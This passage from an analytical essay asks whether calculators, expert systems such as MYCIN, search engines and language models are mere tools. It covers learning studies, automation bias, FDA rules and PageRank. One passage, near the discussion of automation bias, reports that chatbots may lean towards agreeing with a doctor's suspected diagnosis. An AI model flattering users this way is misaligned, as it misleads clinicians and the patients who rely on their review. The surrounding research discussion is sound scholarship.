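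The experiments matter for the four conditions because they separate being able to check an answer from actually checking it. The students could check the answer in time, so in that sense the calculator passed, but most of them didn't, at least when the error was moderate. Checking takes effort, and people have little reason to make that effort when a device has been right every time. Psychologists have found a related tendency, automation bias, among trained professionals. If people fail to check a machine this simple, it is not enough to show that users of a more complicated one have the opportunity to check.

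### "A calculator for words"

When ChatGPT reached schools, the calculator seemed the obvious precedent. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) used the comparison to warn people against treating language models as search engines and to give them a better idea of what the models were for. Two months later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told students in Tokyo that education had a new tool, "sort of like a calculator for words". The Japan Times (2023) reports that he also expected take-home essays never to be quite the same again, and said that teaching and assessment would have to change. By 2024 a speaker on a panel about AI in education had reduced the comparison to "It's just a tool", saying that generative AI was like a calculator and that they could not see what the fuss was about.

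Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), the linguist who recalls that remark, gives five reasons for rejecting it in *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*. Some concern how companies make AI. Workers in Kenya sifted through traumatic material for a dollar or two an hour, and data centres compete with people for water in dry regions. These are serious charges, but they resemble Elavsky's point about the trees felled and iron mined to make a hammer. A language model could have a shameful supply chain and still work just as a calculator does. Her other reasons bear more directly on the comparison. A calculator has one narrow job and doesn't make things up, whereas a chatbot can invent a legal case, and people also use it as a therapist or a boyfriend. Anthony Bucci, whom Willison (2023) quotes, had similarly argued that a calculator, unlike a chatbot, has a well-defined set of uses and responds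 to its keys in well-understood ways.

In *The calculator analogy*, Cristina Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues offer a way to decide which of these differences matter, at least for learning. They grant that the two technologies work quite differently inside, but they think the outcome depends more on which parts of the thinking the student still does. They divide any use of such a device into three stages. Someone first frames the problem and decides what to enter, the device then transforms that input into something else, and finally someone interprets and verifies the output.

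Their example is a group of friends splitting a restaurant bill. A calculator can add the prices and divide the total, but it cannot determine which numbers belong in the sum or why division is the right operation. A person has to set up the calculation and then interpret the result as what each friend owes.

Now suppose one of the friends photographs the bill, gives the picture to a chatbot and asks for a fair split, mentioning that Anna had no wine. The model reads the prices and decides which items are wine. It also has to decide what "fair" means, perhaps by sharing the starters equally and leaving Anna out of the drinks. It does the sums and writes a friendly message telling everyone what they owe and why. The model has now worked at all three stages, and although the friends can still object, they first have to reconstruct the reasoning to find anything they disagree with.

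Of the four conditions, aim covers the first stage and checking covers the last. A calculator can do neither stage, so both stay with the user, but the user of a language model can hand them over. "A calculator for words" therefore describes some uses of a language model well and others poorly. A writer who asks a model to cut a paragraph of her own by a third knows what the paragraph should say and can compare the two versions in a minute. A student who asks for an essay on a book he has not read has handed over the choice of argument and can judge the result only by how it sounds.

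Voinea and colleagues accept that students could always hand over the other stages, by asking a parent what sum to do or copying from a friend. But a student with a calculator had to find a person to help with those stages, and now the student can hand every stage to the same device. The difference is partly convenience, but convenience was also all that the calculator added to tables and slide rules. Voinea and colleagues also point out that a model answers in polished prose that looks finished, while someone still has to interpret the number on a calculator's display.

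Wrong answers from calculators and language models also tend to have different causes. A calculator gives the right answer if the user presses the right keys, so almost every wrong answer is the user's mistake, and the mere-tool claim is correct about who is to blame. A language model can give a false answer even to a clear and sensible question. The rigged calculator in the experiments by LaCour and colleagues was unlike real calculators, but a device that is usually right and occasionally wrong, with nothing on the display to show it, is much more like a chatbot. Chatbot users are at least warned about errors, unlike the students in the experiments. But better models will not necessarily remove the problem, because people get less practice in looking for errors that seldom occur.

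Altman has called language models "a more extreme version" of the calculator, with more extreme benefits. His comparison is better than the panellist's, and experiments can test it. If language models are like calculators, pupils who learn with them should keep their skills when they work without one.

### Learning with a language model

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran such a test with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version set up as a tutor, and the rest with only their books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without help.

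The two scores match the two kinds of test that Hembree separated, with the device and without it. Average pupils' own skills held steady or improved with calculators, but pupils' skills fell with the chatbot. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot was a great success.

The tutoring version largely removed the harm, so the experiment doesn't show that language models are bad for learning in general. The researchers had given the tutor teachers' guidance on each problem and instructed it to offer hints instead of solutions. Pupils who used it did even better on the practice problems, but only about as well in the examination as pupils without AI, so their practice results were still a poor measure of what they had learned. In the terms of Voinea and colleagues, the ordinary chatbot let pupils skip every stage, while the tutor left some of the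 work to them.

Adults show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not worked significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

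*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a different kind of harm. In randomised experiments with over 1,200 people, about ten minutes of AI help made participants do worse and give up more often on later problems without it. In studies that Ellington reviews, by contrast, pupils with a calculator at hand were more willing to tackle difficult problems. The two findings are compatible, because the pupils still had their calculators whereas the participants had lost the AI. People may be more willing to try hard problems when they have a device, and quicker to give up once it is taken away.

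Studies with favourable results outnumber these experiments. Voinea and colleagues summarise four recent meta-analyses of language models in education, which on the whole found moderate to large gains in achievement and smaller gains in motivation and reasoning. They also cite a study in which students who revised AI-written drafts showed stronger critical thinking than students who wrote entirely on their own. But most of the courses in the meta-analyses lasted only weeks and had no follow-up, and the researchers measured achievement in many different ways. An average over such studies can be positive even if unaided skills decline in some of them. The calculator reviews were more informative about unaided skills because they separately reported results from tests taken without a calculator.

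The favourable and unfavourable results may also come from different uses. With calculators, the largest gains came from courses that teachers had designed around them, and Voinea and colleagues expect the same of language models. This part of the calculator comparison is sound. Schools did adapt, and pupils' arithmetic mostly survived, but in classrooms where teachers went on teaching it and decided when pupils could use calculators. A pupil alone with a chatbot at home has no such teaching or limits unless someone builds them into the chatbot or the assignment.

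That affects who is responsible for the result. In the Turkish experiment, the researchers assigned pupils to a chatbot that gave solutions or one that gave hints, so the pupils did not choose which to use. Both groups used a language model to practise mathematics and could have asked it the same questions. The difference in their examination results came largely from instructions that other people had written for the chatbots.

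## Did expert systems advise their users or decide for them?

A calculator carries out a sum that its user has chosen. In the 1970s researchers began to build programs that helped users choose. An expert system applies rules gathered from specialists to a particular case and recommends what to do. Defenders of these systems could no longer say that the user chose every step, so the mere-tool claim became that the program only advises and the professional who acts on the advice decides.

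The best-known expert system is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University developed to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors often have to prescribe before a laboratory has identified the germ. They must judge which germs are likely, which would be most dangerous to miss and which drugs the patient can tolerate. MYCIN's recommendation took account of all this, and the doctor was free to ignore it.

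### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

By the early 1980s MYCIN had about 500 rules, most in if-then form. Rule 545, for example, applies to a patient more than ten days old who has bacterial meningitis, has not had neurosurgery and caught the infection in hospital, and whose stained spinal fluid shows no organisms. It then gives evidence of 0.75 for the bacterium *E. coli*, 0.5 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and smaller amounts for other bacteria.

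MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to determine which organisms to treat, so it searched for rules with conclusions about organisms. It then tried to establish whether the conditions of those rules were met. If it could not work out a condition from other rules, it prompted the doctor for the information.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 about a real patient, a man of 34 with meningitis, although his doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment. MYCIN asked 43 questions. When it asked whether he had caught the infection in hospital, the user typed "WHY" instead of answering. MYCIN printed rule 545, listed the five conditions it had already established and showed that only this one remained. The user then typed "HOW" to see how it had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and got a list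 of seven rules with the strength of the evidence after each. MYCIN recommended ampicillin and gentamicin. When the user rejected ampicillin, the program offered gentamicin and penicillin and compared the two treatments.

The numbers in the rules are certainty factors, a scale that MYCIN's developers devised for the strength of evidence. It runs from 1, when something is certainly true, to −1, when it is certainly false. If two rules support the same conclusion, the program combines their factors as follows:

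CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Suppose one rule supports *E. coli* with 0.6 and another with 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 before certainty, and the second closes half of that gap, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. MYCIN reduced a rule's weight when the rule's conditions were not quite certain. In the 1978 session it assigned a certainty of 0.98 to the infection being bacterial, so rule 545 contributed 0.75 × 0.98, or about 0.74, in favour of *E. coli*. Another rule then raised the total to 0.93.

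Certainty factors look like probabilities, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN's developers had tried a purely probabilistic interpretation and given it up. The formula for combining them quickly turns many weak hints into near certainty. Ten rules of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, even if several of them describe much the same fact. In early versions, a single rule against a conclusion could also cancel eight or nine rules in favour of it, which occasionally led the program to a wrong inference. The developers changed the formula for conflicting evidence in about 1977. They left other known weaknesses alone because MYCIN's recommendations were good despite them.

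A doctor would have had more reason to worry about what else went into the numbers. One rule gives evidence of 0.5 for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* if the patient has serious burns. Several other organisms also infect burned patients, but the rule gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it often kills them and resists most common antibiotics. The 0.5 therefore includes someone else's judgement about which risks to take. MYCIN was unusually open about its reasoning, and a doctor could type "WHY" to see the 0.5. But the doctor could easily take it for an estimate of how likely *Pseudomonas* was, and so adopt the value judgement without noticing it.

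### The comparison with specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN's recommendations was encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a better test. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

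| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where a majority approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable germ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

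The five specialists averaged 55.5%, and MYCIN scored higher than any of them. It beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, which is too little to call it the better prescriber, but it clearly performed at their level. The ratings also show how much good doctors disagreed, since even MYCIN satisfied the judges only two times in three.

This test compared MYCIN with doctors and did not include doctors using MYCIN. No physician reviewed the program's advice before the judges saw it, so the results are evidence that the advice was good, but they leave open whether a user could have spotted bad advice. Yu and colleagues hoped the program would help practising physicians with little experience of a particular infection, who have the most to gain from it and are the least able to correct it. On these figures, a student who replaced MYCIN's choice with her own would usually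 have made the treatment worse. It would have been sensible for her to defer to the program, but if she did, it is hard to maintain that it was only her tool.

### Sold as experts, defended as aids

MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, but companies began to sell expert systems for many other kinds of work. In *The State of the Art*, George Johnson (1984) describes the exhibition hall at that year's convention of American AI researchers in Austin, Texas. A brochure for a product called TIMM read, "We've built a better brain." It promised shorter waits and smaller staffs, and said expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement". IBM, Xerox and Digital Equipment Corporation made more modest claims. John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence, was also there, and admitted that progress had been slower than he'd hoped.

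The builders of medical systems generally described them as aids. MYCIN's opening instructions stated that its purpose was to advise the doctor. Randolph Miller, who worked on the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh from 1973, holds that computer diagnosis should only ever supplement a clinician's own skill. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) explains that diagnosis involves more than matching symptoms to a disease. The doctor also draws out the patient's story, orders tests and sometimes tries a treatment to see what happens.

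The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though it would be unfair to call this hypocrisy, since the salesmen and the physicians were mostly different people. The TIMM brochure offered relief from "bottlenecks caused by the limited availability of experts". A firm that buys the program because it has no expert has no expert to overrule it. A professional's judgement is a safeguard only if the customer keeps employing the professional, which gives up much of the saving.

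Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was less concerned with whether such systems would work than with why people wanted them. In The New York Review of Books he attacked *The Fifth Generation*, a book by Pamela McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two AI companies. They had written cheerfully about "mechanical" doctors and cited English studies in which many patients were more candid with a computer terminal than with a physician, who seemed to disapprove of them. Weizenbaum accepted that many patients preferred computers, but he asked what was wrong with the doctors and whether it might be better to fix that before bringing in a machine. He feared that people would trade away their "right and responsibility to determine their own values" for convenience.

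His review is a polemic that opens by comparing the book's tone to Goebbels, and it contains no evidence that medical programs had harmed anyone. Patients who tell a terminal about their drinking may well get better care. But his argument does not depend on the machine giving bad advice, and the *Pseudomonas* rule illustrates it fairly well. How much toxicity to accept in order to guard against an unlikely but deadly infection is partly a question of values. A doctor who takes the program's answer has let someone else decide that question, even if the answer is good.

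### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Miller and Masarie, who had built an expert system themselves, criticized the oracle model of computer-aided diagnosis, in which the physician brings a case to the program, answers its questions and receives its verdict. They concluded that early developers, themselves included, had chosen too ambitious a model, and thought this was one reason doctors had not taken up such systems.

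In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), Shortliffe agreed with them that the model wasted physicians' special skill in observing patients and gave users too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a particular case. This was a notable concession from the creator of MYCIN. His program had let doctors ask for its reasons, change their answers and reject a drug, but it had chosen the questions and their order, and had done most of the reasoning from the facts doctors supplied.

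INTERNIST-1 was the same kind of program, and it was slow. According to Randolph Miller, a case took 60 to 90 minutes, much of which the doctor spent translating the patient's condition into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings. His team came to realise that most clinicians keep some diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and that they need quick help with parts of the problem.

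In the mid-1980s Miller's team therefore rebuilt the system as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, a set of functions that ran on a personal computer. A doctor could look up which diseases resemble gout, or enter a few puzzling findings and see what might connect them. For a patient with fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top, and left the doctor to choose among them. Another function took the doctor's own diagnosis and showed which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent and what to check next.

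That function reverses the roles of the oracle model, because the program now criticises what the doctor proposes. QMR used the same medical knowledge as INTERNIST-1, so the two differed almost entirely in who took which step. The redesign gave the choice of steps back to the user, as this report's condition of aim requires, and it made checking easier because the doctor already had an opinion to check against. The episode is evidence that the knowledge in a program doesn't by itself determine whether the program is a tool.

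### From "competent human intervention" to independent review

Meanwhile, the claim that a professional stands between the program and the patient had come to matter in United States law. Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to regulate products meant to diagnose or treat disease. In 1987 it published a draft policy on computer products, and a 1989 draft repeated its main points. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, under both drafts the agency did not have to be notified before a product was sold if the product gave an opportunity for "competent human intervention". *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the agency's explanation that the intervention had to come before any effect on health, as when clinicians could use their judgement and experience to check and interpret the output. A program like MYCIN would have fitted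 this description, but a pacemaker would not, since it acts on the heart directly.

The distinction is sensible, and it resembles the difference between the machines that reassured Samuel and those that worried Wiener. But an opportunity to intervene is a weak requirement. A doctor with two minutes and no knowledge of meningitis can reject a prescription but has no good reason to. By 1996 the FDA was considering new rules, which alarmed the software industry (Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation*, 1996). The agency eventually dropped its general policy because it decided that software was growing too complex too quickly for a single policy to cover (Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*).

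Congress required more in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is now exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria, listed in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, and must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes a 2017 draft in which the FDA interpreted this last criterion strictly, requiring that users be able to reach the same recommendations without the software's help.

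MYCIN displayed the rules it used, so a specialist could review the basis of its advice very well. But an inexperienced doctor could not have reached the same recommendation alone, which was the reason for having the program. On the 2017 reading of these criteria, the same program could pass if its maker intended it for specialists but fail if the maker intended it for novices. That seems right, since only the specialists could check its advice.

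The FDA's 2026 update to its guidance kept independent review among the conditions. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that large language models do not meet this condition. A model bases its answer on a long calculation of probabilities that no clinician can inspect. If the clinician asks for reasons, the model produces more text, which may not describe that calculation. Its references may be invented, or they may be real but not support the claim. MYCIN, by contrast, displayed the rule it had applied.

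This argument is a strong reason not to take a model's explanation at face value, but the standard it sets may be too high. Doctors cannot inspect a colleague's brain either. If a model recommends a drug and cites a guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and check whether it fits the patient, however the model arrived at its recommendation. But this takes time, especially when the answer is long and fluent and cites a dozen sources.

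The American test also fails to measure what users actually do, since it concerns only what the maker intends and what the user is able to do. In 2019 the FDA explained that exempt software must "recommend" decisions and not "drive" them, but *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* (2023) points out that the line blurs easily, and that doctors may come to rely heavily on software that no regulator has examined. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the same complaint about European law, which also uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, although the software's practical influence depends on how people behave. European rules at least give the distinction less weight. Software that only informs a diagnosis or treatment counts by default as a moderate-risk device, and its class rises with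 the harm that a wrong decision could do.

### Do people review the advice?

Psychologists had begun to study that behaviour well before the Cures Act. In a classic experiment, published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some students had only the gauges. Others also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

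Sometimes the aid failed to alert students to an event. Students without the aid noticed 97% of these events, while students with it noticed only 59%. At other times the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. These are the two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite other evidence. The missed events are perhaps more worrying, because students with the aid saw the same gauges as those without it and still did worse.

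Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice, though they have more at stake and more training than students in a simulator. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience worse at assessing mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. Gaube and colleagues found that inaccurate advice also lowered physicians' accuracy in diagnosis, but that it made no difference whether the advice seemed to come from an AI system or from a radiologist. Some of what looks like excessive faith in machines may therefore be an ordinary readiness to take advice. Hospitals should still worry about doctors following a program's wrong advice, because a program, unlike a colleague, can repeat it in thousands of cases.

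Many people hope that explanations will solve the problem, and the Cures Act's condition partly relies on them. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which physicians quickly decided which patients needed care first. Explanations made no detectable difference to how far the doctors moved from their own judgements towards the computer's. Some doctors questioned details of the explanation, so they were not ignoring it, but the time pressure may have limited what they could do with it. Still, a program can meet a requirement to show its basis without making its users any more careful.

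Unlike MYCIN, a chatbot may lean towards agreeing with a doctor who mentions her suspected diagnosis when she asks for a second opinion, and she may then take its agreement as confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* suggests asking a neutral question first and recording both judgements before comparing them, though this idea is untested.

Review can also weaken with time, because doctors may lose the skill they need for it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done *without* AI before and after the centres began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is more troubling because the doctors were experienced.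 But the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. The result justifies a randomised trial but does not yet prove that AI erodes skill.

The interviews in *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) are more encouraging. A large proportion of physicians preferred to assess a case fully themselves before using the system's recommendation to question their own view. When they could no longer follow the system's reasons, they often went back to their own assessment. This is close to how QMR was meant to work, though people's accounts of their habits are weaker evidence than their decisions.

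Researchers in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

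The trial tested the program and the radiologists' review together, so their contributions can't be separated. But the low rate of false alarms suggests that the radiologists were not recalling every woman whose image the program had marked. They could see the image, were experts at reading it and decided whom to recall. These conditions for review are about as favourable as one could design, and very different from those of a novice who asks a program for an answer she couldn't have found herself.

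### Who made the decision?

Suppose a junior doctor on night duty is treating the patient from the 1978 session, and her hospital has installed MYCIN. She answers its 43 questions, and it recommends ampicillin and gentamicin. She has never treated this kind of meningitis. She types "WHY" once or twice, finds nothing obviously wrong, and signs the prescription.

She had formal authority throughout. She could have struck out either drug, as the user in the real session did, and no drug would have reached the patient without her signature. But physicians such as Yu, whose name appears on the rules, had decided years earlier which germs to worry about and how much weight a burn should carry, for patients they would never meet. She delegated the judgement and kept the authority to approve it. The mere-tool claim equates the two, so "the doctor always decides" can be true on paper but misleading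 about why the patient got the drug.

One way to find out whether the doctor or the program is deciding is to see what happens when the advice is wrong. If the doctor would catch a dangerous prescription, her review contributes something, and MYCIN can fairly be called her adviser. If she would sign a bad recommendation as readily as a good one, the program is in effect prescribing, whatever the hospital's policy says. A hospital can test this with old cases and a few planted errors, much as LaCour and colleagues did with their calculator. Counting how often doctors click "accept" is not enough, because a high rate may only mean that the advice is good.

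The doctor therefore shares responsibility for the prescription with the people who wrote the rules and the managers who left her to apply them alone. Courts have had to consider a similar division of responsibility where employers let software screen job applicants. The hospital could ask her to write down her own diagnosis before she sees the program's. She could then compare the two and would stay in practice, but each case would take longer, and the hospital may have bought the program to save time.

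## Were search engines neutral indexes of the web?

MYCIN's users knew that they were getting advice, but a page of search results looks more like a book's index, which only shows readers where to find things. The order of search results matters more than the order of an index, which is alphabetical and short enough to scan. A web search can match millions of pages, and few people look past the first results, so whoever decides the order has a large say in what they read. The mere-tool claim therefore fits a search engine less well than an index, even though the user types the words and decides which pages to read.

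### Ranking by links

*The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (1998, reprinted 2012), which Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote at Stanford, explained how their engine ranked results. Engines that relied on matching words gave many poor results. On one major engine, a search for "Bill Clinton" returned a page that contained only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks".

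Their remedy was PageRank, which treats a link to a page as a citation. A page ranks highly if many pages link to it, or if a few highly ranked pages do. The formula for the rank of a page A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T1) is the number of links on page T1. Each page divides its rank equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, reduces the rank each page passes on, and every page also receives a fixed amount, 1 − d. Brin and Page pictured a surfer who clicks links at random but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. The pages where this surfer would land most often rank highest.

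Suppose the whole web consists of a newspaper, a blog and a museum. The newspaper links to both of the others, the blog links to the museum, and the museum links to the newspaper. With d at 0.85, the formula gives:

- newspaper = 0.15 + 0.85 × museum
- blog = 0.15 + 0.85 × newspaper/2
- museum = 0.15 + 0.85 × (newspaper/2 + blog)

If every page starts with a rank of 1, the first round gives the museum 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5, or about 1.43. When the calculation is repeated with the new values, the ranks eventually stop changing. The table shows the final ranks, along with the results of two other settings.

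| Page | d = 0.85 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.85, but the bored surfer always restarts at the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Newspaper | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| Blog | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The newspaper and the blog have one incoming link each, so a simple count would rank them equally. PageRank puts the newspaper far ahead because its link comes from the museum, which has a high rank and links to nothing else. Lowering d brings the three pages closer together. Changing where the surfer restarts moves the newspaper into first place, although the links stay the same.

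Brin and Page suggested this last variation themselves, as a way to personalise results and make the system harder to trick. The links don't determine which version is right, so a designer has to choose. Boldi, Santini and Vigna, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, call the choice of d "eminently empirical" and note that most people kept the original 0.85. Treating links as a sign of importance was also a choice. *Method for scoring documents in a linked database*, the PageRank patent, says a highly cited document should count as important "regardless of its content". Google also combined PageRank with other evidence, such as the position and type size of the search words on a page, using what Brin and Page called "many tunable parameters".

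They nevertheless described PageRank as an "objective measure" of citation importance that corresponds well with people's subjective idea of importance. It is objective in that anyone using the same links and settings would get the same numbers, but this doesn't guarantee that the numbers match people's judgement. *Beyond PageRank* (2006) reports a later test in which PageRank put pairs of pages in the right order 56.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That test left out the words of the search, which Google's engine relied on heavily.

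Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". An engine could slightly boost results from friendly companies, and users would find this very difficult to detect. They therefore wanted a competitive engine that was transparent and belonged to the academic world, though their own company, Google, came to be funded by advertising.

### Objective results and protected opinions

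In 2004, the top Google result for the word "jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site, and campaigners petitioned Google to remove it. A Google representative replied that algorithms alone determined the results and that these essentially reflected popular opinion on the web. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) quotes him as adding, "We're not able to make any manual changes to the results." Google displayed a notice saying that it was disturbed by the results too, but did not change the ranking.

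Grimmelmann (2009), in *The Google Dilemma*, paraphrases this defence as "don't blame us, the computers did it". It resembles the mere-tool claim, but it attributes the effects to everyone who writes web pages rather than to the user. Grimmelmann, a law professor, replies that a computer is a glorified abacus that does what its programmers tell it to do. Google's programmers had not decided to promote Jew Watch, but they had written the criteria that ranked it first and revised them whenever they thought users would prefer other results. Samuel had used the same premise to reassure people about machines, but Grimmelmann uses it to show that Google had a part in the outcome.

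Google also made this defence to investors and the public. Its 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter* called Google's results "unbiased and objective". A page on its website promised "no human involvement or manipulation of results", according to a complaint that a judge summarised in *Kinderstart.Com, LLC v. Google, Inc* (Fogel, 2007).

By then Google had won a case with a very different argument. Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that placed advertisements and links for its clients on highly ranked sites. These links raised the clients' rankings, and Google considered the trade a threat to the integrity of PageRank. In 2002 Search King's score on Google's public ten-point scale fell overnight from 8 to 4, and the company sued. Google argued that its rankings were opinions, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In January 2003 the court agreed that a statement of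 relative significance is "inherently subjective" (Samson, *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*). Search King's lawyer asked how anyone could "invent" an opinion, pointing out that Google held a patent on PageRank and that PageRank's inventors had presented it as truly objective (Princeton CITP, *No Injunction for SearchKing*, 2003).

Volokh and Falk (2012) made the fullest case for the opinion defence, at a time when regulators were reportedly examining whether Google favoured its own services. Their paper, *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results*, compares a search engine to a newspaper editor who decides which stories go on the front page. They argue that using algorithms makes no difference because people write them, and that Google's engineers made an editorial judgement when they chose to rank pages by incoming links. Google had commissioned the paper,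 and Volokh said he wrote it "as an advocate" (The Volokh Conspiracy).

The two defences are compatible if "objective" means only that Google applies one rule to everybody and does not sell positions in its results. A teacher's marking scheme expresses her opinion of what makes a good essay, but she can still apply it impartially. Google's 2004 letter similarly compared the company to a well-run newspaper, whose advertisers do not influence its articles. But the representative who answered the campaigners in 2004 went further and cited the algorithm as evidence that the ranking was not Google's doing. An opinion that the Constitution protects has to be somebody's opinion, so Google could not consistently say both that it had no view about Jew Watch's importance and that its rankings were its own speech.

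Search King's case also casts doubt on the claim that Google could not change results by hand. According to Samson, Google conceded in that case that it had deliberately lowered Search King's score below what its normal algorithm would have given. If so, it made this concession over a year before its representative denied being able to make manual changes. Grimmelmann reads Google's reply more cautiously, as saying that *if* it had adjusted the results, it would have had good reason to. It probably did have good reason, since people looking for a florist want one that other customers liked, not one that paid for links.

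Volokh and Falk address the apparent inconsistency by saying that Google never guaranteed neutrality, and that courts have let publishers advertise their rankings as objective without treating those rankings as statements of fact. This may settle whether Google can be sued, but it doesn't make the results a neutral index. If anything, defending them as opinion implies that they are not. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann later described search engines in a third way, as advisers that help users find what they want. On that view, users cannot expect a uniquely correct ranking, but they can complain if the search company misleads them about what it considers relevant.

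### Do popular pages become more popular?

Volokh and Falk also argued that users who found Google's results skewed would switch to another engine. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had rejected that argument in *Shaping the Web* (2000), one of the first studies of the politics of search, on the grounds that users cannot judge an engine by pages it never shows them. They argued that search engines systematically favoured some sites, partly by design and partly by accident, and that popular and wealthy sites tended to benefit. They thought this betrayed the web's promise as a public good where people with little money or power could find an audience. They wanted companies to disclose how they ranked pages and governments to support alternatives.

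Their point about competition is strong, and Brin and Page had also written that even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. Their proposal for disclosure is more doubtful, because disclosing detailed rules would also help people who sell links. Showing that an engine favours some sites is not enough either, because, as Grimmelmann observes, any order puts some pages first and leaves others off the first page.

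In terms of the four conditions, the user chooses the goal of a search but only some of the steps. Witten notes that users choose their search terms but have no control over the engine's strategy. The user's ability to check the results is also limited. She can open the first result and see that it is poor, but like the manager with two hundred applications, she does not see what the system passed over.

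Ranking by links may also create a feedback loop. People find the page at the top, some of them link to it, and the new links help keep it there. In *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity* (2004), Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy looked for this effect in 154 websites over seven months. The most popular 20% of pages received about 70% of the new links, while the least popular 60% received almost none. In their mathematical model, a new page of good quality took about sixty times as long to become popular when people found pages only through a popularity ranking as when they surfed at random.

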